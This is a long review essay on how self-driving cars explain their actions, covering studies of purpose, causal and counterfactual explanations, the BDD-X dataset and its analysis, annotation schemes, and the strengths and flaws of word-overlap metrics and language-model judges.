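Gyevnar and colleagues' headline finding is that people judged purpose explanations significantly better than counterfactual ones, but explanations written for the cause prompt did just as well. In a regression that allowed for differences between scenarios, explanations and raters, the purpose prompt raised quality by .09 compared with the counterfactual prompt (95% confidence interval .05 to .13), and the cause prompt raised it by .10 (.05 to .14). Both effects are small, whether the units are rating points or standard deviations. Because they are so similar, they give no reason to choose "to let the pedestrian cross" over "because a pedestrian is waiting".

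The effects on the trust question were even weaker. Both prompts scored .04 above the counterfactual prompt, and the interval for the purpose prompt, −.01 to .09, included zero.

Counterfactual explanations did worse even though they were the longest, at 24.61 words on average, and longer explanations generally got higher ratings. Extra words helped counterfactuals less than they helped other explanations. It's unclear how this applies to a car's display, which has room for perhaps four words.

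The counterfactual prompt may have put the answers at a disadvantage. It asked people to invent changes to the scene, but the raters judged the answers as explanations of "why the self-driving car behaved as it did". Some writers struggled to think of any change, especially when the car was slowing down for a sharp bend. A counterfactual chosen to remove the actual cause might do better than a collection of imagined alternatives.

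The case for purpose in particular rests on a different finding, that raters gave an explanation higher marks for quality and trust if they thought it concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, whatever prompt it answered. This "perceived" purpose was the best single predictor of both. The researchers removed one predictor at a time and scored how well the rest fitted the quality ratings, with lower scores meaning a better fit. The score was 14,262 without perceived purpose, 14,139 without road layout and laws, and 14,108 without other road users. The order was the same for trust (14,712, 14,633 and 14,577).

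This finding is more impressive than the comparison of prompts, but there is reason for caution. The same person rated both the purpose and the quality of an explanation, so someone who liked it may have rated it higher on every scale. This seems more likely with a vague question about goals and intentions than with a question about whether the explanation mentioned other road users.

Causal content also had two scales, whereas purpose had one. When the researchers removed the scale for other road users, the scale for road layout and laws could still account for some of the ratings. Removing both would have been a fairer comparison with removing purpose. A law can also appear in an explanation as either a cause or a goal. In the top-rated purpose sentence for the crossing, for example, the car acted "to obey traffic laws".

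Finally, the explanations differed in many ways besides purpose. The regression controls for some of these differences, such as the number of causes mentioned, but it can't control for everything that makes one explanation more thoughtful than another. A direct test would take one sentence about the crossing and vary only whether it includes a purpose.

The ratings also do not show whether stating a purpose helps people predict what the car will do. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their participants were all in the United States and explained the visible behaviour of an animated car. No driving software controlled that car, so none of the 986 explanations could be faithful or unfaithful to a driving system's actual decision process.

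### Human drivers and automated ones

Half the writers in the first study saw the blue car described throughout as a "self-driving car", while the other half saw it described only as a "car". Gyevnar and colleagues expected the two groups' explanations to differ if people are reluctant to credit machines with goals. The explanations did not differ reliably in rated quality or perceived purpose, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference.

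They infer that designers can use purposes to explain artificial agents without any disadvantage. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people write about an automated car with as much goal language as an ordinary one. It does not show that readers accept this language equally for both, because it varied the label for the writers, but several of the questions that all the raters answered called the car "self-driving". The ordinary "car" also had no visible driver, and some writers may not have pictured one.

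People do seem to distinguish humans from machines in other settings. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), participants were more likely to attribute an incongruous remark to misunderstanding when it came from an AI than from a human. They treated the AI as a conversational partner but did not attribute to it the deeper intention that irony requires. People may find it easier to attribute purposes to a self-driving car, since a purpose such as "to let the pedestrian cross" requires a much less sophisticated mind than a joke does.

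### Simpler tasks favour counterfactuals

Before the HEADD study, the evidence favoured counterfactual explanations. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people saw an app's decisions with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or plain descriptions. Satisfaction was 0.76 standard deviations higher with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trust ratings were 0.88 higher. Causal explanations did no better than descriptions on either measure.

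Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested what people could do with causal and counterfactual explanations. Their main example was an app that judged whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. A causal explanation might be that Zoe was under the limit "because she drank few units of alcohol", and the matching counterfactual that she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Other participants used a fictional app about the safety of chemicals, a subject they had no everyday knowledge of.

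In the first experiment, 177 people rated explanations of the app's decisions in 16 cases and then predicted its decisions in 16 new ones. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful, but predicted equally well after either kind of explanation. Their average accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Gyevnar and colleagues cite this work as an example of counterfactuals improving prediction, but this experiment did not show that.

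The second experiment asked 173 other people to imagine that the new cases were about themselves and decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had read counterfactuals more often made decisions that agreed with the app. But the advantage came from cases with good outcomes. When the person was over the limit or the chemical was unsafe, causal explanations helped more. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works best when it explicitly mentions the bad outcome, whether it happened or only could have.

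In two further experiments, the app was always wrong, and counterfactual explanations lost their advantage. Participants found them no more helpful than causal explanations, and neither kind of explanation brought their answers closer to the app's. In the alcohol task, participants mostly relied on what they already knew.

The conflict with HEADD is smaller than it looks. A blood-alcohol app applies a formula to a few inputs, and the person's drink count has no purpose for the app to explain. "If she had drunk more" also shows which way an input would have to move to change the result, which is useful when the result is close to a threshold. A car at a crossing responds to other people, who may respond to it in turn, and an observer can easily think of it as having a goal. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest this difference as a reason why the preference found in the earlier app studies might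 not carry over to cars. Their suggestion is plausible, but the studies also differed in who wrote the explanations, how long they were and the content of the prompts.

Both lines of research include warnings against treating ratings as a measure of understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes one study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust without significantly improving people's predictions, and another in which they improved predictions without reliably raising confidence or trust. An explanation that passengers like at the crossing might therefore not help them predict what the car will do at the next one.

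A newer experiment, reported in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), tested explanations designed to include goals. They come from software that explicitly stores its beliefs, desires and intentions and uses them to explain its actions. An agent that fetched coffee from the kitchen might cite a desire (to get kitchen coffee), a belief (a staff card is available) and a "valuing" (it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee). At the crossing, a valuing might be that the car prefers a short wait to steering round the pedestrian. Neither "a pedestrian is waiting" nor "to let the pedestrian cross" includes that preference.

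Winikoff used 104 people's responses to scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone to compare full explanations, shorter ones that answered "why this instead of that?", and no explanation. Median trust was higher with the short explanations than with the full ones (3.5 against 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone), but neither kind reliably raised trust compared with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Goals, beliefs and preferences may all belong in a complete account of the stop, but a passenger probably shouldn't get all of them at once.

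### The risks of goal language

Gyevnar and colleagues identify two risks in explaining a car by its goals. One is that the wording can make the car seem human. "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" can lead people to imagine that the car cares about the pedestrian. They may then expect it to have other human abilities, such as noticing that somebody looks drunk or distracted. Gyevnar and colleagues say such biases are hard to predict, and they did not measure any.

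A company could also use goal language to shift blame. Suppose a car brakes too late and hits somebody. "The car tried to stop" presents the car as a well-meaning driver who was unlucky. "The detection software registered the pedestrian too late" directs attention to the people who built and tested the software. Both sentences could be true of the same collision, but the second is much more useful to an investigator.

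A purpose is also easy to supply after the fact. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that attributing intentions depends on context and allows more than one answer. It adds that under the intentional stance, a reason is the best explanation somebody could give for an action. By that standard, "to let the pedestrian cross" could count as the car's reason even if the car had stopped for the van. Such a reason may usually be good enough for predicting what the car will do, but it is very close to a post-hoc rationalisation.

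Developers can avoid some of these problems through wording. "Stopping to let the pedestrian cross" gives the purpose without claiming that the car wants or tries to do anything. It is uncertain whether passengers would like this wording as much, because the HEADD scale combined goals, desires and intentions in a single question. An explanation could score high on that question either by stating the purpose of the stop or by making the car sound like a person.

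## How the structure of an explanation is analysed

In the HEADD study, 382 people rated 986 explanations. Software can analyse far more, as long as the wording of a sentence indicates well enough the reason it gives. In X-Blocks, Zadeh and colleagues used software to analyse more than 16,000 explanations from BDD-X, the dataset that Kim and colleagues released. The results depend heavily on how people came to write those explanations.

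### Who wrote the sentences in BDD-X

BDD-X contains 6,984 dashboard-camera videos of about 40 seconds each, 77 hours in total, mostly of city driving. Humans drove all the cars. Kim and colleagues hired people to explain the driving through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test. They imagined being driving instructors, marked when each action began and ended, and typed what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. They could pause and rewind the video. Together they annotated more than 26,000 actions.

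BDD-X can't show how often people would offer a reason unprompted, because workers had to fill in both the action box and the reason box. The form also showed a sample entry, "The car is stopping" plus "Because the light is red", which probably encouraged people to write "because" rather than "to" or "so".

The reasons in the training portion of the dataset are more varied than the actions, using 1,668 different words compared with 906. To check whether the reasons were specific to each video, Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 998 videos. In 165 clips, both workers described the action in identical words. Their reasons for those clips scored 200.72 on CIDEr, a measure of shared wording, while a reason taken from another clip with the same action scored 136.72. This suggests that two people who watch the same clip tend to give similar reasons, though both could be wrong about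 why the driver acted.

Forms of "stop" are the most frequent words in BDD-X's action descriptions, occurring 6,879 times. In the reasons, "light" occurs 6,116 times and "pedestrian" only 649 times, so any pattern for stopping in the dataset is mostly about traffic lights and queues.

### Sorting explanations into driving contexts

Zadeh and colleagues used a pre-processed version of BDD-X with 16,392 explanations. They joined each action to its reason, producing sentences that averaged 13.8 words, and sorted the sentences into 32 driving contexts. They started with contexts from existing catalogues of driving scenarios, and a transport researcher revised the list after reviewing dashboard-camera footage. The car at the crossing could fall under "pedestrian interaction", "right-of-way management" or "static obstacle avoidance", which includes parked cars that block a lane.

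Three OpenAI language models sorted the explanations in a procedure called RACE. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini each identified the action, its trigger and any competing contexts, then chose a label. If they agreed, RACE kept that label. If they disagreed, GPT-4o labelled the sentence too, and RACE used the majority label, or GPT-4o's label if all three differed. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled "The car slows quickly because the silver car was cutting it off" as "vehicle following adjustment", but GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o both chose "moving hazard evasion", which became the final label.

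Each explanation gets exactly one label. This works for "because a pedestrian is waiting", which gives one cause, but some real explanations give more than one. For example, one worker explained an action by saying that another car had cut in and that pedestrians were approaching the crosswalk. Zadeh and colleagues want the label to reflect the dominant cause, but the sentence doesn't indicate which cause that is.

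### What the accuracy figures measure

Two experts checked RACE by labelling a sample of about a tenth of the explanations, plus all those from the very rarest contexts. They worked without seeing each other's labels or the models'. Accuracy is simply the share of RACE's labels that match. Some labels would match by luck, so Zadeh and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

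κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 stops into "traffic light" and "pedestrian" and agree on 80 of them. If both use each label 50 times, they would agree by chance on half the stops (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5), so κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each instead uses "traffic light" 90 times and "pedestrian" 10 times, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ falls to (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11. They still agree on 80 stops, but they never both label a stop "pedestrian".

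With 32 contexts, chance agreement is low, so kappa stays close to accuracy:

| RACE compared with | Accuracy | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90.37% | 0.89 |
| Second expert | 79.88% | 0.76 |
| Both experts, where they agreed | 91.45% | 0.91 |
| Consensus labels | 60.22% | 0.57 |

Zadeh and colleagues' headline figure is 91.45%. The 60.22% figure is based on the consensus labels, which cover only the cases the experts had disagreed on and met to settle, not the whole sample.

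The arithmetic supports this reading. RACE matched one expert on 90.37% of the sample and the other on 79.88%, and it was right on 91.45% of the part where the experts agreed. Since RACE can match at most one expert where they disagree, they must have agreed on at least 85% of the sample. RACE was therefore right on more than 77% of the whole sample, so its accuracy can't be as low as 60.22%.

Combining the two parts gives an overall accuracy of about 87%, a fairer summary than either figure alone. It also follows that RACE's label matched the first expert's on more than 80% of the disputed explanations, although it matched the experts' final label only 60% of the time.

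It's less clear that three models are better than one. GPT-4o alone scored 84.22% where the experts agreed. But under the published procedure it labelled only the sentences that the two smaller models had disagreed on, which were presumably harder.

All these figures are about contexts. Zadeh and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the part of X-Blocks that detects causes and purposes.

### From sentence to slots

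The structural analysis starts with dependency parsing, in which software links each word to the word it depends on. In "The car is stopping before the crossing because a pedestrian is waiting", the main verb is "stopping". "Car" depends on it as its subject and "crossing" as a place, while "waiting" heads a subordinate clause that begins with "because". From these links, the software counts clauses and prepositional phrases and notes features such as negation.

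A set of rules then looks for a rationale. A sentence counts as having a "causal or purpose construction" if it contains any of the following:

- a causal marker, such as "because" or "therefore"
- a longer causal expression, such as "due to" or "as a result"
- a purpose phrase, such as "in order to"
- a verb of causing or preventing, such as "cause" or "avoid"
- a noun that names a cause and follows a preposition.

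The result is a single yes or no. "Because a pedestrian is waiting" and "to let the pedestrian cross" both count as yes, so X-Blocks can't show whether people give causes or purposes more often. Finding out would require splitting the rules so that each kind of reason is detected separately.

The yes or no becomes part of a "syntactic signature", along with the type of main verb (motion, stop or yield, state, or other), the number of prepositional phrases, the arrangement of clauses and whether the sentence is active or passive. Sentences with the same signature form a "grammar family". Finally, the software replaces the words with slots to produce a reusable template. Three sentences about the crossing would fill the slots roughly like this:

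| Sentence | Agent | Stop verb | Place | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The car is stopping before the crossing because a pedestrian is waiting." | The car | is stopping | before the crossing | because a pedestrian is waiting |
| "The car is stopping to let the pedestrian cross." | The car | is stopping | none | to let the pedestrian cross |
| "Pedestrian ahead, stopping." | none | stopping | ahead | none |

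The scheme handles the last sentence worst, although that sentence would suit a car's display best. The pedestrian is obviously the reason for the stop, but no word in the sentence indicates this. Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the parser can misanalyse short, telegraphic sentences.

### Hard cases for the rules

Zadeh and colleagues analyse their example "The car stops at the red light" as having an agent, a stop verb and a prepositional phrase, but no cause. Any driver would take the red light as the reason, because cars must stop at red lights. "The car stops at the crossing" has the same grammar but implies much less about why the car stopped, since cars routinely drive over empty crossings. A program would need information about traffic as well as grammar to distinguish the two sentences.

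The opposite error is to accept a marker that introduces no real reason. "The car stops because it is stopping" contains "because", so it passes the first rule and fills the cause slot. Rejecting every reason that repeats the action would also reject "The car is stopping because the truck ahead is stopping", which is informative. Such sentences may well be common, as forms of "stop" occur 3,430 times in the BDD-X reasons. "The car avoids the van" could also be wrongly accepted, because "avoid" is on the list of verbs although the sentence only states an action.

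"The car waits for the pedestrian" is even harder to analyse. Zadeh and colleagues put "for pedestrians to cross" in the cause slot, but without "to cross", only a preposition and a noun remain, as in "waits for ten seconds". The rule about nouns after prepositions might identify the pedestrian as a cause, but only if it can separate reasons for waiting, such as pedestrians, from lengths of time, such as seconds.

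These errors affect any count of explanations that include a reason, and they don't necessarily cancel out. They would be fairly easy to measure. Two people could mark the causes and purposes in a few hundred sentences, and the detector's output could then go through the same kappa test as the context labels.

### Patterns in stopping and yielding

X-Blocks also scores how typical each word is of a context. It first reduces words to their dictionary forms, so that "crossed" and "crossing" both count as "cross", and drops function words such as "at" and "to". The score is:

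z = (log-odds of the word in this context − its log-odds in all the others) / standard error

The odds of a word are its count divided by the combined count of all other words. Zadeh and colleagues first add a small amount to each word's count, based on its frequency in the whole dataset, so that rare words don't dominate.

Suppose the explanations about pedestrians contain 2,000 words and the rest contain 98,000. "Crosswalk" occurs 60 times in the first group and 20 times in the second, while "unicycle" occurs once, in the first group. If the extra count is a tenth of each word's total, the difference in log-odds is 3.1 for "crosswalk" and 4.6 for "unicycle". Dividing by the standard error gives 13.8 and 1.4, so "crosswalk" ranks as far more typical of the pedestrian explanations.

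In BDD-X, the most typical words for pedestrian interaction include "pedestrian", "crossing", "crosswalk" and "walking". For traffic signals, they include "light", "red", "green" and "stopped". These results are not very surprising, because RACE derived the contexts from the same sentences, so an explanation that mentions a pedestrian was likely to be placed under pedestrian interaction.

In contexts that involve obeying rules, such as stop signs and school zones, people mostly use compact sentences with stop verbs or state verbs. A typical template is an agent, a stop verb, a prepositional phrase and an optional cause, as in "The car stops at the sign because it must give way." Another has an agent, a state verb and an optional cause, as in "The car is waiting for pedestrians to cross." In contexts that involve moving through traffic, such as merging, people use motion verbs and say where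 the car is going.

The length of the reason also varies. When the driver reacts to a hazard, people usually give the reason in a single clause. For planned manoeuvres, such as changing lanes before an exit, they more often add several phrases or a subordinate clause. Zadeh and colleagues conclude that a car should explain itself concisely when time is short and can say more about its plans.

That is sensible advice, but BDD-X is weak evidence for it. The people who wrote the short explanations were at a computer and could rewind the video, so they were not short of time. There may be less to say about a sudden hazard than about a planned lane change. Zadeh and colleagues also didn't test any of the templates on users, and people's writing habits don't show which sentence a passenger or a supervising driver would understand fastest.

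Zadeh and colleagues also suggest that a car could choose from a small set of templates, which would make its explanations easier to control and audit. Their sentences are all in English and about driving in the US, and they say that other languages and driving cultures need separate studies.

### Drivers who explain their own driving

The BDD-X workers explained someone else's driving. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) instead recorded a driver explaining his own. He was a British driving instructor who said his thoughts aloud as he drove round London, a technique known as commentary driving. The researchers analysed three one-hour videos, which included 87 stops, most commonly caused by traffic lights, people crossing and queues.

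The instructor usually announced what he had observed, then what he planned to do, and made general remarks once the car was moving steadily again. For each observation, he gave the type of road user, its action and its location. At the crossing, an explanation in this style might be "Pedestrian waiting on the left, so we'll stop." He also used counterfactuals, for example to explain why he had not tried to go round a bus.

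BDD-X explanations have the opposite order, with the action before the reason. But that order came from the two boxes on the form, so the X-Blocks templates that put the cause last may reflect the form more than natural speech. Announcing the observation first makes sense when the message comes before the action, because the listener can look for the pedestrian before the car starts to brake. However, the observation-first order came from one man with previous experience of commentary driving, and he may have learned it along with the technique.

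Omeiza and colleagues then built software that explains actions in the instructor's style. It predicts the car's action from hand-labelled facts about lanes and traffic lights, and turns the most influential facts into a sentence such as "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" means the car itself. Twenty drivers in the UK judged explanations of 12 short clips. On average, 14 drivers rated the explanations of stops as correct, but only about two rated the explanations of lane changes to the right as correct.

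In one clip, the car was changing lanes, but the software identified the manoeuvre as going straight on. The explanation it generated was that the light was green, "so ego moves straight". This sentence has exactly the intended structure but is wrong about what the car did.

*NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study from the Queensland group behind X-Blocks. It collected explanations of 2,050 events from 35 experienced drivers, five of them instructors, on a 14.5 km route through Brisbane. A researcher in the front passenger seat asked about manoeuvres when it was safe to talk. For other events, the drivers gave or completed their explanations afterwards while watching 15-second clips. The median length was 13 words for explanations during the drive and 19 for those afterwards. The BDD-X median is also 13, although the people who wrote those explanations could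 take as long as they wanted.

Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues analysed the kind of awareness each explanation expressed, rather than its grammar. In "perception" the driver noticed something, in "comprehension" the driver said what it meant for the driving, and in "projection" the driver anticipated what might happen next. "There's someone at the kerb, so I need to stop, because they might step out" includes all three. Of the explanations drivers gave on the road, 89.0% included perception, 93.6% comprehension and 69.1% projection. X-Blocks has no slot for projection, so "they might step out" would go into the cause slot, as would "a pedestrian is waiting".

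The 69.1% figure for projection is less reliable than it looks. Three people labelled a subset of the data. One found projection in only 13.2% of the explanations, while the other two found it in 71.9% and 59.7%. The researchers judged that the first had interpreted the category differently, and excluded that person's labels when deciding the final labels for projection. They may well be right, but the figure then depends on a definition that one of three experienced annotators read quite differently.

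All three annotators agreed about comprehension on 79.2% of the explanations, but their score on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was only 0.05. They had found comprehension in almost every explanation, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement.

NARRATE avoids relying on onlookers by asking the drivers themselves, who were in Australia rather than the US. But drivers may not know exactly why they braked, particularly when a researcher asks them a few seconds later.

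### Recording the causes themselves

Developers can also decide on the structure of an explanation before anyone writes it, rather than analysing finished sentences. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's annotators first watched two seconds of video and listed what might influence the car. They saw the next six seconds only after making this list, then chose a driving decision from a fixed set and wrote a sentence linking it to factors they had already listed. This stops them from citing something that happened after the decision, which BDD-X workers could easily do because they could rewind the video.

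The list of decisions separates yielding to a road user, such as a pedestrian, from stopping at a fixed control point, such as a red light, while X-Blocks puts both in one verb type. Reviewers also send back circular reasons, such as "the car stops because it is stopping". If a car is queuing at a red light, annotators should cite the stopped car ahead rather than the light.

That last rule keeps explanations short but discards part of the cause. *CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026), another NVIDIA project, keeps the whole chain. Human experts annotated 2,066 clips with links from actions to their causes. If the car stops for a van and the van has stopped at a stop sign, the record links the car to the van and the van to the sign. Weaker "influenced-by" links cover things that may have contributed. At the crossing, the pedestrian could get a "because-of" link and the van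 an "influenced-by" link, so an annotator wouldn't have to choose between them.

Annotating in such detail takes between half an hour and two hours of expert work for each 20-second clip. The links also cover only causes, so the record has no separate place for a purpose such as "to let the pedestrian cross". Schmalfuss and colleagues replaced sentences with a structure that software can check piece by piece, but the annotators still worked out the causes by watching video, as the BDD-X workers did.

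## How explanation quality is scored

Experts can need two hours to record the causes in a 20-second clip, so most developers work with whole sentences and give each one a single score. That score can hide a serious error, such as when a car correctly stops for a pedestrian who is crossing but says it is stopping for a cyclist.

An evaluator might want a score to capture any of five properties:

- The action is correct if the car really is stopping.
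- The reason is correct if it names what led to the stop. In practice, most methods check only whether it agrees with a reason that somebody gave after watching the video.
- The explanation is complete if it includes everything the recipient needs. A remote operator may need to know about the double-parked van, while a passenger may not.
- It is clear if people understand it the first time they hear or read it.
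- It is useful if it helps people do something, such as predict the car's next move.

Each scoring method captures some of these properties better than others:

| Method | Correct action | Correct reason | Completeness | Clarity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference sentence | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | No | No |
| Language model as judge | Yes, with a good reference | Partly | If the prompt asks | If the prompt asks | No |
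| Ratings by people | Yes, if they see the video | Partly | As an opinion | Yes | As an opinion |
| Side-by-side preference | Only relative to the other text | Only relative to the other text | As an opinion | As an opinion | As an opinion |
| Prediction task | No | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |

None of these methods examines the software that chose the action, so even a perfect score for the stated reason doesn't establish that the software chose the action for that reason.

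### Counting matching words

Word-overlap metrics compare a generated sentence with a human-written reference sentence. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the three that researchers most often use for driving. BLEU measures precision, the share of the generated words and short phrases that also occur in the reference. METEOR combines precision with recall, the share of the reference that the generated sentence covers. CIDEr gives less weight to words that are common across the dataset.

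Suppose the reference is "The car stops because a pedestrian is crossing the road", and that this is what happened.

| Generated sentence | True? | Matching words | Matching two-word phrases | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The car stops because a cyclist is crossing the road." | No | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 66 |
| "The car comes to a halt to let someone on foot go by." | Yes | 3 of 13 | 1 of 12 | 0 |

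The only words that the true sentence shares with the reference are "the", "car" and "a". BLEU-4, the usual version of BLEU, combines the precision for phrases of one, two, three and four words:

BLEU-4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For the false sentence, this is (9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) = 0.66, or 66 on the usual 100-point scale. The true sentence shares no three-word phrase with the reference, which makes the product zero, and so the score is zero. BLEU also lowers the score of sentences shorter than the reference, but neither of these is shorter.

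The other two metrics do slightly better. METEOR normally counts synonyms as matches, so it might match "halt" with "stops", but it is unlikely to match "someone on foot" with "pedestrian". CIDEr would probably lower the score for "cyclist" more than BLEU does, since "pedestrian" is much rarer in driving explanations than "car" or "because", but it would still score the true sentence close to zero.

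More reference sentences per clip would reduce the problem, since one of them might say that the car stopped "to let someone cross", but most clips in BDD-X have only one.

### Separate scores for actions and reasons

BDD-X separates the action from the reason, so researchers can score each on its own. Kim and colleagues did this for their 2018 model, and also had three people rate each of its sentences for 250 clips, from 1 (correct and specific) to 4 (major error). The judges saw either the action or the reason, never both, so that one could not affect the rating of the other. For the best version of the model, a majority of the judges accepted 93.5% of the actions but only 66.0% of the reasons.

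The human judges and the automatic metrics ranked two versions of the model differently. One version generated reasons without using the driving controller's attention, and the other used that attention directly. The version that used it had a higher CIDEr score for reasons (66.1 against 62.0), but the judges accepted slightly fewer of its reasons (62.4% against 64.0%). The difference in acceptance is only four clips, which is too small to be strong evidence that either version gives better reasons.

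*SafeAuto* (2025) compares its own system with three earlier ones on BDD-X, again with separate scores:

| System | Action, CIDEr | Reason, CIDEr | Action, BLEU-4 | Reason, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 model | 215.8 | 69.5 | 32.3 | 7.3 |
| ADAPT | 247.5 | 102.6 | 34.6 | 11.4 |
| DriveGPT4 | 214.0 | 102.7 | 30.0 | 9.4 |
| RAG-Driver | 260.8 | 109.1 | 34.3 | 11.1 |
| SafeAuto | 337.4 | 96.0 | 38.6 | 9.4 |

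The first row uses a variant called CIDEr-D, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. SafeAuto has by far the best scores for actions, but its CIDEr score for reasons is the lowest of the four newer systems. It checks proposed actions against traffic rules and looks up similar past drives, which may help more with naming a manoeuvre than with explaining it. Averaging the two CIDEr scores would put SafeAuto first and hide its low score for reasons.

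SafeAuto's score of 337.4 for actions is more than twice what one person's descriptions scored against another's. When two BDD-X workers annotated the same stretch of video, their descriptions of actions scored 142.6 against each other and their reasons 97.5, while randomly paired sentences scored 39.4 and 28.4. The comparison is rough because these clips differ from those in the table. Still, SafeAuto is unlikely to be describing the driving twice as well as a person. More plausibly, it has learned the dataset's common phrases and so matches the reference wording more closely.

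*Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (Mallick, Geiger and Kelava, 2026) gives some support for this. They trained a small video model on BDD-X and noticed that it learned the most frequent outputs first and added detail only in the last rounds of training. Its CIDEr score of 105.9 covers the action and reason together, so it doesn't show how many of the reasons were right.

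They also tested Video-LLaVA, a general video model, without training it on BDD-X. It scored 1.6 when asked what the car did and why. Its score rose to 8.2 when they told it to answer in the form "The car takes (action) because (reasoning)" and to include details such as traffic signals. Both scores are very low, but it isn't clear how much of that is due to bad explanations and how much to wording that differs from BDD-X's.

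### Language models as judges

A language model is an obvious replacement for counting matching words because it can recognise that "someone on foot" is a pedestrian. The model acting as judge usually receives a question, a person's answer and the system's answer, and grades how well the two answers agree.

Grading instructions can be very simple. *Prune2Drive* (2025) prints a ChatGPT prompt for grading answers to DriveLM, a large set of questions and answers about driving scenes. ChatGPT must rate each answer out of 100 by its closeness to the correct one, and be "accurate to single digits like 62, 78, 41". The prompt doesn't specify how many points to deduct for a wrong reason, so an answer could score 62 because it gives a false reason for a correct action or because it leaves a detail out of a correct explanation. This grade makes up 40% of the system's overall score.

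Marcu and colleagues at the British self-driving company Wayve trained a smaller model, Lingo-Judge, solely to grade answers. This text classifier compares an answer with each of two human answers, estimates the probability that it is correct, and keeps the higher estimate. They trained it on answers that people had marked as right or wrong, and it agreed with people on 95% of a held-out set. It grades the whole LingoQA test in about 10 seconds, whereas GPT-4 took over 13 minutes.

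To compare automatic scoring methods, the researchers had people score the answers of 17 models, then checked whether each method ranked the models in the same order. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. Lingo-Judge reached 0.95, GPT-4 0.94, METEOR 0.88, CIDEr 0.85 and BLEU 0.84.

BLEU does surprisingly well here, given how badly it scores the two sentences about the crossing, because the comparison uses each model's average over many answers. A judge that wrongly accepts ten false answers and wrongly rejects ten true ones still gets the average exactly right. Ranking models is useful to developers, but finding false explanations requires a judge that is right about individual answers.

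LingoQA also shows how word-overlap scores can mislead. People who saw a single frame of each video scored 10.6 on BLEU, while Wayve's own model scored 15.0. Lingo-Judge accepted 81.8% of the people's answers and 60.8% of the model's, a ranking that is surely more accurate.

Research outside driving suggests how well language-model judges grade individual answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which tests local knowledge, language models' grades correlated with people's at about 0.6 to 0.8 per answer, better than any word-overlap metric. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language-model judges and found that 36 correlated with people at 0.8 or higher. Only 27 of those also passed a stricter test of exact agreement, based on Cohen's kappa. The stricter test matters because a judge that adds 20 points to every answer can correlate perfectly with people and still pass explanations that they would fail.

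Judges of this kind have a few known weaknesses:

- They can reward long, fluent answers. Lingo-Judge accepted 45.4% of the answers from a model called FUYU, while people gave it only 17.7%. Marcu and colleagues say that long incorrect answers may get high ratings.
- They depend on the reference. Lingo-Judge never sees the video. If the reference mentions the pedestrian and the system correctly mentions the van, the judge has no way of confirming that the van exists.
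- They may not transfer. Marcu and colleagues expect Lingo-Judge to do worse on new questions and on answers written in a different style.

LingoQA and its judge are still in use, for example in the evaluation of *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026).

Fixed rules can replace a judge, but they have loopholes too. *Cross-Stage Coherence in Hierarchical Driving VQA* (2026) uses rules to check whether a model's statements about a scene contradict each other. According to the paper, a plan can score well even if it lists both "brake to a stop" and "keep going at the same speed". This is because a plan that hedges this way mentions all the right keywords.

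### Good scores without a usable picture

A judge that compares texts can also give high marks to an explanation that has nothing to do with the scene. Xie, Kong and colleagues tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) with a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked 12 vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, about driving scenes, then repeated the questions with solid black images in place of the originals. GPT-3.5 graded the answers using detailed instructions that covered correctness, coherence and whether the explanation supported the answer.

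OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 75.8 out of 100 on planning questions with the real images and 73.2 with the black ones. On questions about what other road users would do next, it scored 51.3 and 49.1. Some other models scored much lower without the real images. The largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 49.4 to 5.6 on the same prediction questions, so the grading does sometimes penalize answers given without the real images.

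Xie and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to general knowledge. "Slow down and watch for pedestrians" is sensible advice near almost any crossing. The questions also contain clues, such as which camera shows an object and where it appears. In the original DriveLM questions about the car's own movement, the correct answer was "going straight" 78.6% of the time, so they rebalanced these questions for DriveBench.

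*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which is about traffic videos, offers two simple measures of the problem:

Blind Gap = accuracy without video − accuracy from random guessing

Visual Gain = accuracy with video − accuracy without video

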